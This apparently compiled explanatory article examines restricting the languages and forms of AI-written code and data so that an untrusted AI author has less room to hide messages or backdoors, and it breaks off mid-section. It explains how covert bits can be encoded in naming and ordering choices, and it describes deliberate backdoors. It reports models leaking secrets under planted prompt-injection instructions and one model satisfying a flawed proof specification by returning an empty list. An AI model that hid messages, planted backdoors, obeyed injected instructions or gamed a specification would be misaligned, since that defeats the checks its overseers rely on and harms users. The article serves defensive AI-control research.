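# Restricting the languages and formats of AI output to leave less room for hidden payloads

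## What an AI-written artifact can hide and how its form matters

Output restriction is a family of safety measures for AI systems that write code, data or answers for people to use. The user limits the form in which the system may deliver its work, which leaves less room for harmful content that the user would fail to notice. Security engineers have worried since the early 1970s about programs that leak data through innocent-looking outputs, and language designers have long removed features that programmers kept misusing. Applying these ideas to an AI author that may be working against its users is newer. Nobody has settled which restriction is worth its drawbacks, or whether form is the right thing to restrict.

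An AI system writes an artifact, which is anything it hands over for use, such as source code, a configuration file, a proof, a test or an answer. The user usually relies on the AI because making the artifact by hand would take too much time or skill, and so can't check it by redoing the work. Instead, a checker examines the artifact before it reaches the user. The checker can be a program that accepts or rejects artifacts by fixed rules (such as a parser or a type checker), a human reviewer, or both. As a precaution, the user treats the AI system as an untrusted author that might hide something, even without evidence that it would.

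### Two kinds of payload

A payload is content hidden in an artifact, and there are two kinds. One is a message to a reader, such as another copy of the system, a later session of the same one, or a person outside. The author can encode the message in how the artifact is written, and the artifact can still do its job perfectly. The other kind is a backdoor, which is code that misbehaves only under conditions its author chose. A backdoor works without a reader, but someone has to run the code.

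The split goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer running someone else's program, the "service". Even if the customer's system blocks all unauthorized access, the service can hurt the customer by failing to perform as advertised or by leaking the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical solution to bad performance short of certifying the program, but he noted that wrong outputs at least leave the customer with evidence, while a leak generally leaves none. The rest of the paper is about preventing leaks, which he called the confinement problem.

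Correct outputs offer little reassurance that a program has no backdoor. A backdoored program gives correct outputs until the condition that triggers it occurs, so the first evidence of the backdoor appears when it is already doing damage.

### Accidents and deliberate flaws

Software also contains plenty of harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and most tools for finding flaws were developed to catch accidents. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) documented 50 real flaws and sorted them partly by whether someone had introduced them on purpose, because the remedy depends on it. They argued that more code review and testing should reduce accidental flaws reasonably well, but are much less likely to help if the serious flaws are malicious, since a programmer who knows how the review works may well be able to disguise one.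 For malicious flaws, they suggested more trustworthy programmers and more penetration testing (hired attackers trying to break in). The advice about trustworthy programmers is of little use when we don't know whether the author can be trusted.

A trapdoor is hidden code that responds to a special input, and a logic bomb is code that lies dormant until a set time or event. Tests miss them because, unlike with an accidental bug, the author picks the trigger and will choose one that ordinary tests are unlikely to hit.

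An accidental flaw and a deliberate one can look the same in code. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson described changing a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, so that it mistranslated certain programs. In a passage that LeFebvre (1985) copied to a mailing list in *Trojan horses*, Thompson said the change would be called a bug if it were accidental, but should be called a Trojan horse because it was deliberate.

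The best-known real case is an attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel. On 5 November 2003, Larry McVoy noticed a change in a secondary copy of the source code that lacked the usual pointer to a record of approval. According to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), someone had apparently broken into the server and added two lines that looked like routine error checking. Because one character was missing, the code set the user's identity number to zero instead of comparing it with zero. Zero is the number of the "root" account, so any program that called the function in a particular invalid way would have gained full control of the machine. McVoy overlooked the missing character, as he admitted in a message that Ladd (2003), in *Re*, quoted on the kernel developers' mailing list. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) calls the change a simple typo at first glance,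 but this function has no reason to change user identities, which shows that the change was deliberate. Even so, at least one reader who commented on the Freedom to Tinker post still attributed it to an exhausted developer cutting corners.

The change was caught because its paperwork was missing, before anybody had studied the code. This is a single failed attempt, and successful ones do not get written up in the same way, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers catch such changes.

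### Counting the room for a message

Suppose the checker would accept any of N artifacts for the same task. These N artifacts are the hiding space, from which the author is free to choose. If the author and a reader have agreed on a numbering beforehand, the author can send the reader the number 37 by handing over artifact 37, while everyone else sees an acceptable piece of work. A message hidden in this choice can carry up to log₂ N bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Doubling the number of acceptable artifacts adds one bit. When an artifact involves several independent choices, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add.

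*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) adopted the logarithm as a measure of information in general, on the condition that all choices are equally likely. The formula needs its "up to" because that condition may not hold. Honest authors prefer some names and layouts to others, and an untrusted author that wants to pass for an honest one has to stay near those preferences, so it can hide fewer bits using the same set of choices.

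Lampson described an earlier case of this kind, in which a service leaks data through its bill. The service's owner must get a copy of the bill, and the service can encode data in the amounts. Lampson wrote that suitably restricting the form of bills cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures. To eliminate it, he proposed that the customer calculate the bill from specifications published by the vendor, so that the service could not encode anything in it.

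Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories gave the problem its most familiar form in 1984. In his prisoners' problem, two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, and the warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read everything in them. The story stands for a real worry about treaties. A country that hosts monitoring equipment under a nuclear test ban wants to read every message the equipment sends, to be sure it contains only what both sides agreed on.

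Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how that check can fail. If each message has two encrypted versions that decrypt to the same text, the host can decrypt whichever one arrives and find the expected text. The intended receiver also notes which version it was, and so learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. He found far more room in two digital signature schemes of the time, where a signed message was about three times as long as its text. A third of that length was needed for the text and a third for protection against forgery. The remaining third was wasted, and could carry a hidden message as long as the open one. May (1993), in *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, scanned the first page of a later Simmons paper and posted it to a mailing list. That page puts the capacity of one such channel at the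 full log₂ of the number of session keys the sender can choose from.

The host in this story correctly confirms that the message is right. But several versions of it would have been right, and the choice among them carries the information, so no check of correctness can detect it.

Work on AI systems has adopted the same measure. In *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, Tailor (2026) studies language-model agents that collude through messages a policy allows, and finds that the hidden capacity grows with log₂ of the number of valid alternatives unless a fixed rule picks among them. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) applies the formula to defense. Rounding an image's average brightness to one of B levels limits what that feature can carry to log₂ B bits per image.

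### A worked count

Consider a very small programming task, a function that returns the largest number in a list. Suppose it uses five local names, which don't affect what the program does, and each has 16 equally good options. Suppose also that four of its statements can go in any order and that three different algorithms would work. The checker accepts every combination.

| What the author chooses | Accepted options | Bits | Bits with names and order fixed |
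|---|---|---|---|
| Five local names, 16 options each | 1,048,576 | 20 | 0 |
| Order of four statements | 24 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| All together | 75,497,472 | 26.2 | 1.6 |

One trivial function can therefore be written in about 75 million acceptable ways, which gives 26.2 bits of capacity, enough to spell any five letters. A rule that fixed the names and the order would remove about 94 per cent of that capacity without changing what the function does. The remaining 1.6 bits come from the choice of how to solve the problem, which such a rule doesn't affect.

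The figure of 16 options is made up, but the order of magnitude is reasonable. Researchers use the same freedom to watermark code with harmless hidden marks that let someone trace it to the AI system that wrote it. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), the style of capitals and underscores in each multi-word variable name carries two bits. Eight kinds of equivalent code forms also carry one bit at each place where they occur. An average file has about 22 such places, so it can hold about 22 bits before counting any names. The order of operands accounts for 8.1 of those places, or 37 per cent. *SynMark* (2026) hides 8-bit messages while the model is generating the code, and recovers them better than competing watermarks do after somebody has renamed the variables. Renaming variables may therefore not remove a hidden message.

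A count of this kind covers only the artifact. The untrusted author may also have side channels, which are ways to leak information through running time or some other trait outside the official output. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, lists channels that include the time between an agent's calls, whether it makes a call at all, and its choice among legitimate phrasings and orderings. Its stated aim is to limit such channels to a rate that operators can model and monitor, since it holds that nobody can eliminate them completely.

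### Why bits do not measure a backdoor

The number of bits in a message limits how much it can contain, but doesn't measure how useful it is to the reader. Shannon called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem", but it matters for security. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), on monitoring the traffic in and out of AI computing clusters, warns that a system could do a long computation in secret and then signal only the result, which may be very short, through the small channels that remain. It does not expect bulk data theft through those channels. Counting bits is still useful because a lower limit rules out longer messages.

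Counting hidden bits does not measure how dangerous a backdoor is. The Linux change depended on a single character, which determined whether the code made a comparison or an assignment. That choice holds only one bit of information, yet it was enough to give complete control of the machine.

The small function illustrates this with numbers. Suppose that names and order are fixed and that the checker is a set of a hundred test lists. A fourth algorithm passes all hundred tests but returns a wrong number for one particular list that is not among them. Accepting it raises the number of accepted algorithms from three to four and the capacity, log₂ N, from 1.6 bits to 2. That is a small increase, yet the user may now be running a backdoor. The names can carry 20 bits, which leaves much more room for a message, but no choice of names will make the function return a wrong answer.

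A backdoor needs only one harmful program to be accepted, so the risk depends on whether the rules still admit any behaviour that is harmful on some input or at some moment. That depends on the specification, the machine-readable statement of what the artifact must do, and on how much of it the checker enforces. A restriction can work well against one kind of payload and do nothing against the other. For example, fixing the names does not exclude the fourth algorithm, and a specification strict enough to exclude it still leaves all 20 bits in the names.

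### The proposals

Proposals to restrict form fall into four groups, illustrated here with the function that finds the largest number in a list. The first would require the AI system to write the function in a memory-safe language, which prevents a program from reading or writing memory outside its allotment, or in a language with deliberately few features. The second would accept the function only with a machine-checked proof that it returns the largest number for every list. The third would require the function to be in canonical form, the only version allowed among equivalent programs. The fourth would have the user supply the list and receive only the largest number instead of a function.

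The opposing view is to restrict what the code can do rather than how it is written. The function can be written in any way, but it runs in a sandbox where it can only read the list and return a number. Lampson likewise described confinement as something a customer imposes on a program while it runs, not as a property of the program itself.

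## The case for memory-safe and deliberately limited languages

The first proposal, to restrict the programming language, aims to make some attacks impossible to write. Reviewers can miss flaws, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried, but a compiler that rejects a whole class of programs does so every time, whoever the author is. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this case for code that AI agents write. They note that a type system catches errors before the code runs and gives guarantees for all inputs. They see types as a middle ground, because the precise specifications needed for full verification are often unavailable or impractical.

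A language's rules can make a backdoor harder to hide. In 2003, an intruder tried to add one to Linux by disguising an assignment as a comparison, which was possible because C allows an assignment inside a condition. Rust, a newer language for the same kind of low-level work, doesn't, because a Rust assignment has no true-or-false value to test. The intruder could still have set the user's identity number to zero in Rust, but only in a separate statement, which would have been much harder to mistake for error checking.

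### Undefined behaviour

C and C++ also leave a wider gap between what the source appears to do and what the program does. Their standards class certain errors as undefined behaviour, meaning that the program may do anything once one occurs. Examples include reading past the end of an array and using memory after the program has released it. In *Safe Coding*, a report on engineering practice at Google, Kern (2025) notes that the C standard lists more than 200 such errors.

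Compilers use this freedom to make programs faster. They may assume that undefined behaviour never happens and delete any code that the assumption makes redundant. Kern gives the example of a function that looks up a number in an array of 42, at a position that is the sum of two inputs. The function rejects negative inputs, adds the two, and then rejects the sum if it is negative or too large for the array. If one input is the largest number that an integer can hold and the other is positive, the sum overflows and, on ordinary hardware, comes out negative. The check for a negative sum should catch this, but such an overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler may assume that two non-negative numbers never have a negative sum and drop the check. Version 14.2 of gcc, a widely used compiler, does this at a low optimization setting, and the finished program reads memory far outside the array.

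Anyone reviewing this function would see a check that the running program doesn't contain. Kern presents this mismatch as a trap for honest programmers, but an untrusted author could use it on purpose and would have a good excuse if somebody found it.

Memory errors also let an author keep harmful instructions out of the artifact. Kern points out that these errors can allow an attacker to run any code with the privileges of the faulty program. The source then needs to contain only the error, and the harmful instructions arrive later as input, so a reviewer could read every line without finding them.

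### How Rust closes the gap

Rust guards against the bug in Kern's example in two ways. First, it defines the result of overflow. Depending on the build settings, either the program stops or the sum wraps round to a negative number, so the compiler isn't allowed to delete the check for a negative sum. Second, array access has its own check. In Kern's simplified version of a Rust list, the list stores its length beside the address of its data, and every access compares the requested position with that length. One comparison is enough because positions have a type that can't be negative. If the comparison fails, the program stops with an error, so it wouldn't leak data even if the author left every check out of the function.

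Bounds checks don't stop a program from using memory that has already been released. In C, two parts of a program can hold the address of the same piece of memory, and one can release it while the other keeps using it. After the release, the program may store something else there, such as a password. Rust gives each value a single owner and releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. The compiler works out how long both will last and rejects the program if the reference could outlast the value.

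The compiler also rejects programs in which one part could change a value while another part is still using a reference to it. This prevents data races, where two threads of a program use the same memory at once without coordinating and at least one of them changes it. Data races are also undefined behaviour in C. Java, Go and Python instead prevent the use of released memory with a garbage collector, which frees memory only when the program can no longer reach it.

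Some programs have to break these rules, for instance to control hardware or call a library written in C. Rust allows this inside a block marked "unsafe". Such a block is an escape hatch, a language feature that switches off a check. The code in these blocks then becomes part of the trusted base, along with the compiler. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the whole program's guarantee to hold.

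### What Google and Android measured

Kern extends the approach beyond memory and calls this safe coding. He calls an operation risky if it is safe only under a condition the programmer must ensure. Google's tools forbid risky operations in ordinary code and allow them only in small modules that ensure the condition themselves. Experts must approve each module before it is added.

Database queries are one example. In an attack called SQL injection, a stranger types database commands into a web form, and the program makes them part of a query. Google's query functions accept only a special type of string, which programmers are meant to build from text in the program's own source. If they pass an ordinary string, the program doesn't compile. Kern writes that the hundreds of applications using these functions have had no reported SQL injection flaw for more than a decade.

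The main evidence for memory-safe languages comes from Android. Around 2019 its developers began to favour them for new code, while leaving most of the existing C and C++ in place. Google (2024) reported that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, with the 2024 figure extrapolated to the full year. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

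Vander Stoep also compared the languages directly. Developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and they fixed it before any public release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. The Rust figure is very imprecise because it is based on a single flaw, but even a sizeable error would not close the gap. The flaw was in unsafe Rust, and Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable.

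The Rust code was also easier to work with. For medium and large changes, developers rolled back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and the Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Many of the engineers wrote both languages, so differences in skill are less likely to explain these results.

In June 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidance in favour of memory-safe languages. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls them "the most comprehensive mitigation" for memory-related vulnerabilities. NSA (2025) urged organizations to consider whether switching is practical for them and said they needn't rewrite all their existing code. The agencies also acknowledge in the guidance that other languages sometimes "remain practical necessities"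 (quoted in ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*).

These figures mostly concern honest authors and accidental flaws. Kern says safe coding is meant to help well-intentioned developers, and he does not offer it as protection against authors who may be malicious. He admits that a determined programmer could convert untrusted text into the trusted string type and the code would compile. This hardly matters at Google, because such code looks so wrong that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it.

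A bounds check works whatever the author intended. But the drop in Android's vulnerabilities reflects memory errors that honest programmers used to make by accident. An untrusted author that wants to cause harm can choose a different kind of flaw when memory errors are blocked, so the overall risk may fall much less than the Android figures suggest.

### Stricter languages

A memory-safe program can still delete files or send them to a stranger. Stricter languages further limit what an author can write.

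| Restriction | What the author can no longer write | Examples | What the author can still write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Access to memory outside what the program was given | Safe Rust, Java | Code that deletes or sends files |
| No ambient access | Use of files or the network that the user did not grant | WebAssembly, Monty | Misuse of whatever the user did grant |
| Guaranteed termination | Programs that might run forever | eBPF, CEL | Programs that finish with a wrong result |
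| Built for analysis | Constructs that an analysis tool can't follow | Cedar | Rules that are precise but wrong |

A program has ambient access if it can open files or contact the network without anyone granting it permission. WebAssembly, a low-level instruction format for browsers and servers, gives programs no ambient access. A WebAssembly module works in its own block of memory and can call only the functions that its host supplies. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) mentions WebAssembly engines as memory-safe environments for untrusted agent code. These engines protect the host, but a C program compiled to WebAssembly can still corrupt its own data, and the compiler may already have dropped a check like the one in Kern's example.

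Developers have recently built small interpreters for code that AI models write. Monty, from the software company Pydantic, runs a subset of Python. According to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, which labels it experimental, a program in Monty can reach files, environment settings and the network only through functions and folders the user explicitly provides. Monty can also limit running time and memory. It starts quickly too. In a benchmark from Pydantic's *Monty*, a new sandbox took 0.8 milliseconds and a local Docker container took 195, though Monty had a pool of sandboxes ready and Docker started from nothing. Willison (2026) had an AI coding tool examine Monty and reported in *pydantic-monty investigation* that code that uses a missing feature generally fails with a clean error.

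Even if a language has no file access, an attacker can get out through a flaw in the interpreter that runs it. In April 2026 Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could get a secret out of a public Monty server, and someone did it this way in less than 48 hours. The company fixed the bug and re-audited the unsafe code around it. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports no escape in the second round and announces a third for August 2026, with a bounty of up to $20,000.

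Others restrict an existing language instead of writing a new interpreter. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an AI agent that answers questions about medicines by writing short Python programs. A checker rejects any program that contains a banned construct, and the agent may import only four standard modules. A further barrier blocks Python's features for inspecting its own internals, which might otherwise give a program access to the host. The checker rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the agent's programs, so the ban rarely interfered with this narrow job.

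Odersky and colleagues went further with Scala, a general-purpose language. Their agents write code in a "safe mode" that forbids unchecked type conversions, runtime reflection (a program's ability to inspect its own structure) and other ways around the compiler's checks. Every permission is a value in the program, called a capability, and the compiler tracks which code can use it. Secret text arrives in a wrapper that accepts only functions without capabilities, so the agent's code can process a secret but cannot write it to a file or send it anywhere.

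Unlike safe coding, this design explicitly treats the model as a possible attacker. The researchers gave two models 131 trials each, most with malicious instructions planted in files and some with direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The researchers wrote the attack prompts, so the result is little evidence of how the design would fare against a model that searches for compiler flaws on its own. They also note that the types don't stop the agent from giving wrong answers or from leaking a bit of a secret through how long a computation takes, and that the language rules don't cover any outside command the agent may run.

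The timing of the check matters for backdoors. *LACUNA* (2026), another design for type-checking an agent's actions, notes that interpreters for a language subset enforce their rules only at run time, so a script can fail halfway and leave an inconsistent state. A compiler checks the whole program before it runs, including branches that would lie dormant until a trigger, and rejects it if any part breaks the rules. An interpreter would still block a forbidden call in such a branch, but the user would learn of it only when the trigger occurred.

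A language can be limited further by requiring every program to terminate. Linux runs small programs in a language called eBPF inside its kernel, the core of the operating system, where one mistake can endanger the whole machine. Before the kernel loads such a program, a verifier checks that it ends after a finite number of instructions, uses memory safely, and reaches only a subset of the kernel's memory and functions (Shachnai et al.). According to slides from HAIC (2025), a cybersecurity institute in Helsinki, the verifier also applies a limit of one million instructions and rejects programs with instructions that can never run. Rejecting those programs also removes one place to hide a message.

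The verifier also rejects harmless programs. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, explains that it follows loops one iteration at a time, so even modest nested loops can hit the limit of a million instructions. Programmers then have to rewrite ordinary loops in a special pattern. The limit ensures that no accepted program can hang the kernel, but a backdoor can fit well within it.

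Policy and configuration languages can be stricter still, because each has only one job. Starlark, a cut-down Python for describing how to build software, doesn't let programs access the network or the clock. CEL, Google's language for short conditions such as "the user belongs to this group", has no general loops, so every expression ends. Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, leaves out loops and other features so that a tool can analyze every possible request. For example, the tool can compare two versions of the rules and find a request that one allows and the other refuses. An untrusted author can still write a valid Cedar rule that lets the wrong person in, and the comparison helps only if the user has a trustworthy version to compare it with. SPARK, a subset of the language Ada, allows similar analysis of general programs.

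### Code that the rules do not reach

A language rule covers only the code that is checked against it. Unsafe blocks are the most obvious gap. They contain about 4 per cent of Android's Rust, and Vander Stoep considers a complete ban unworkable for an operating system. Many tasks given to AI systems are less demanding, and a Rust compiler setting can forbid unsafe code throughout a library. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, recommends telling AI coding assistants to avoid unsafe blocks "unless absolutely necessary" and to justify each one. That is sensible advice for an honest assistant, but an untrusted one may ignore the instruction or write a false justification, so only the compiler setting gives any assurance.

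Foreign code is another gap. If a Rust program calls a C library, the program is exposed to all of C's undefined behaviour. Build scripts and macros can do harm before the program is even started, because they run on the developer's computer during compilation. Gerhorst et al. (2025), in *Mitigating Bugs in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, took account of this when they put a Rust compiler in front of the eBPF verifier. They disabled all unsafe features and procedural macros, which are small programs that generate code during compilation.

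Dependencies, the outside packages that a program uses, may be the widest gap. A single line can bring in thousands of lines by another author. OpenSSF warns against malicious packages and ones the AI has made up, since an attacker can publish harmful code under an invented name. Odersky and colleagues close part of this gap by letting code in safe mode use a library's global functions only if the library follows the same rules or a programmer has vouched for it. When a programmer vouches for a library, their judgement becomes part of the trusted base.

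### Backdoors in plain logic

Critics can still object that a deliberate backdoor needs only ordinary logic, not a memory error. A login function that accepts one extra password can be memory-safe, and so can a payment program that rounds in the wrong direction on a certain date. The fourth algorithm for finding the largest number, which gives the wrong answer for one particular list, opens no files and always finishes. Its author could write it in safe Rust, in Monty's Python or in Odersky's safe mode.

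Supporters reply that reviewers do better when they have fewer kinds of flaw to look for. In C, a reviewer has to check whether each line might corrupt memory used elsewhere in the program. Kern argues that people can't do this reliably for a large program. If the compiler rules out that class of flaw, the reviewer can trust that the code does what it appears to do and concentrate on what the program is supposed to do. Experts review the few risky modules, and Kern argues that they should review each whole module, not just its unsafe blocks.

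The reply is convincing about disguise. In a language without undefined behaviour or escape hatches, the author has to write harmful logic into the source, where reviewers could find it, though they may still miss it. The Android figures don't show how often reviewers would find it, because they count memory errors, and Landwehr and colleagues expected review to help much less against malicious flaws. The benefit probably depends on the length of the code. A reviewer can read all of a ten-line access policy and check for an extra password, but one could easily be hidden in 50,000 lines of safe Rust.

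Switching to safe Rust does little to prevent hidden messages, because the author can choose names and the order of independent statements as freely as in C.

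## The case for accepting only code that carries a proof

Memory safety and stricter languages don't rule out an algorithm that finds the largest number in every list except one. Requiring a proof that the algorithm works for every list can, because no valid proof exists, however innocent the code looks. The user then doesn't need to trust the author or even read the code.

### A packet filter with a proof attached

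*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed this arrangement for operating systems and called it proof-carrying code. Its main example is the packet filter, a small program that checks whether each packet of data arriving from the network should go to an application. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel's memory there.

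The host, here the kernel, first publishes a safety policy. The policy for packet filters has four rules. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, and it may write only to the scratch area. It may jump only forwards in its code, which ensures that it ends. It must not change certain processor registers. The host also guarantees certain conditions when it calls the filter, for instance that every packet is at least 64 bytes long.

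The producer then writes the filter and a proof that it obeys the policy. The host works out for itself what must be proved, going backwards through the code from the last instruction and adding a condition for every read and write. One of the filters reads eight bytes starting at position 8 of the packet, so one condition is that the filter may read there. The host guarantees that a filter may read eight bytes from any position that is a multiple of 8 and less than the packet's length. Since 8 is a multiple of 8 and less than 64, the condition follows. The host then checks that the proof establishes all the conditions.

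Finding a proof can take ingenuity, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from the permitted rules. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C. Tampering doesn't help an attacker either. If someone changes only the code, the host will normally derive different conditions, which the old proof doesn't fit. If they also change the proof to match, the new code still obeys the policy. A digital signature is weaker in this respect because it establishes only where a program came from, and people can sign unsafe programs.

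Necula and Lee wrote four filters of 8 to 47 instructions. With their proofs, the filters took up 385 to 1,024 bytes, and the host took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds to check each one. The filters then ran without any further safety checks, about ten times as fast as filters in the interpreted language that was standard at the time. Compared with a filter in that language, the fourth filter had saved as much time as its proof had taken to check within 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the network they measured.

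The hard part was producing the proofs. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, handled most practical filters automatically in 5 to 10 seconds, but these filters had no loops. For a routine with a loop, they had to write the loop invariant (a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop) by hand. They considered this the main obstacle to automatic proofs for general programs, and warned that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with the length of the code.

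The idea has recently been revived for eBPF, the successor to packet filters, because eBPF's verifier rejects some harmless programs. In an example from *Keel* (2026), which presents a formally verified proof checker for the Linux kernel, a program writes some data into an 800-byte buffer and then writes more into whatever space remains. This is safe, but the verifier rejects it. Sun (2025, in *bpf*) explained to the kernel developers that the verifier tracks a range for each value but not how the values are related, so it can't determine that a larger first write leaves less room for the second. Sun proposed that the kernel hand the difficult reasoning to a program outside it and check the proof that program sends back.

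### From packet filters to AI systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof-carrying code is the only way to be sure of controlling AI systems more capable than people. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, so a valid proof is just as good from an untrusted author as from a trusted one. Checking a proof also takes little computation. They mention a checker for the proof language Metamath that has 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

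Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing a specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. They want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI assistance. AI systems can do the rest, except for writing the proof checker. The deployed product would generally be ordinary code rather than a neural network, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily. Powerful hardware would run only programs that came with a proof.

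To support the claim that this is the only way, they cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. But this argument applies only to a mathematical description of the system, and a real machine can depart from its description. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and adds that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

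*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches that make the description of the world a separate part of the design. These approaches have three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right. In the packet-filter example, the world model corresponds to the host's description of the processor and the host's promises about how it will call the filter. The specification is the set of four rules, and the verifier is the proof checker.

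Without a world model, a specification can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs. This is enough for a function on lists, but not for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, since harm depends on what happens after somebody follows the advice. Translating a program from C to Rust is an intermediate case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying that the new program behaves like the old one and has none of the security flaws on a given list. The world model then needs to cover only the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

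Any error in the world model weakens the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a proof that covers n steps, where the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, the guaranteed probability is only about 37 per cent. They reply to sceptics that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a fair reply for open-ended AI systems, but the objection is weaker for proofs about small pieces of code, where the world model can be little more than the rules of the programming language.

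*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes applying the same principle to an agent's actions instead of its code. The agent attaches a short certificate to a proposed action, and the host can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all of its private data.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI systems to start writing proofs at scale soon, and there is now good evidence that they can. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 6,000 lines of proof that part of a compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. The model had a template and human guidance, and the theorem covers only programs that terminate. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs. A human set the goals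 and reviewed the specifications. The researchers accepted the rest without review, solely because a proof assistant or a verified checker had accepted it.

### What an ordinary specification leaves open

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but programs that behave differently can meet the same specification. Necula and Lee's policy, for example, doesn't restrict which packets the filter accepts. A filter that rejected every packet from one sender would satisfy all four rules. The kernel would be safe, but the application would never receive those packets.

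*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests AI models on writing code with proofs, includes a specification with a flaw that is easy to overlook. The specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It required the result to be in order, and it required that a number appear in the result if and only if it was in the original list and occurred once in the result. A model discovered that a program could always return the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. Both sides of the second requirement refer to the result, so when a number is missing from the result, both sides are false and the requirement is met.

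This specification accepts any selection of the original numbers, as long as they are in order and without repeats. A list of ten different numbers has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, acceptable results, which leaves ten bits of choice each time the program runs. An untrusted author could write a program that uses this choice to send messages in its output, or one that drops a particular number whenever it occurs, and could supply a valid proof for either.

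*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) has useful terms for such cases, though it deals with the rules computers follow when they communicate. A step is well specified if the rules permit exactly one next state. It is a gap if they permit none, and a fork if they permit two or more. At a fork, two programs can both follow the rules and reach different states.

### The unambiguity constraint

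Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, propose accepting a specification only if it has no gaps or forks. Djinnlang is a language in which people write specifications and never executable code. A language model writes the code, along with proofs that it meets the specification. The model must also prove two statements about the specification itself. The first is unambiguity:

∀x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

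Here x stands for the inputs, pre(x) means that they meet the stated preconditions, and q(x, o) means that the specification accepts o as the output for them. The formula states that any two acceptable outputs for the same inputs are equal. The second statement is existence:

∀x: pre(x) ⇒ ∃o: q(x, o)

This means that every permitted input has at least one acceptable output. This condition is necessary because a contradictory specification would satisfy the first formula trivially, by accepting no outputs. With both proofs in place, each permitted input has exactly one acceptable output, so the author has zero bits of choice (log₂ 1) about what the program returns. The faulty sorting specification would fail the first formula because, for a list containing only the number 1, it accepts both that list and the empty list.

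Henniger and colleagues describe the constraint as a thorough form of AI control, a field that studies safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to subvert them. It formally guarantees that the model has no power over the program's outputs, whereas many such safeguards only make a backdoor less likely to get through. The model still controls matters such as speed. They add that people almost never need to read the code, as with the output of an ordinary compiler. The constraint doesn't ensure that the specification matches what the user wanted, since an unambiguous specification may still describe the wrong function.

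### Proving things about the largest number

A few lines of Djinnlang specify a function that finds the largest number in a list, without describing how to search the list. One line requires the list to have at least one element. The next, `r in list`, requires the result r to be in the list, and the last two require every x in the list to satisfy `x <= r`.

A conventional program called the translator turns these lines into definitions and proof obligations in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A proof obligation is a statement that somebody must prove before the verifier accepts the program. The model has four tasks for this function:

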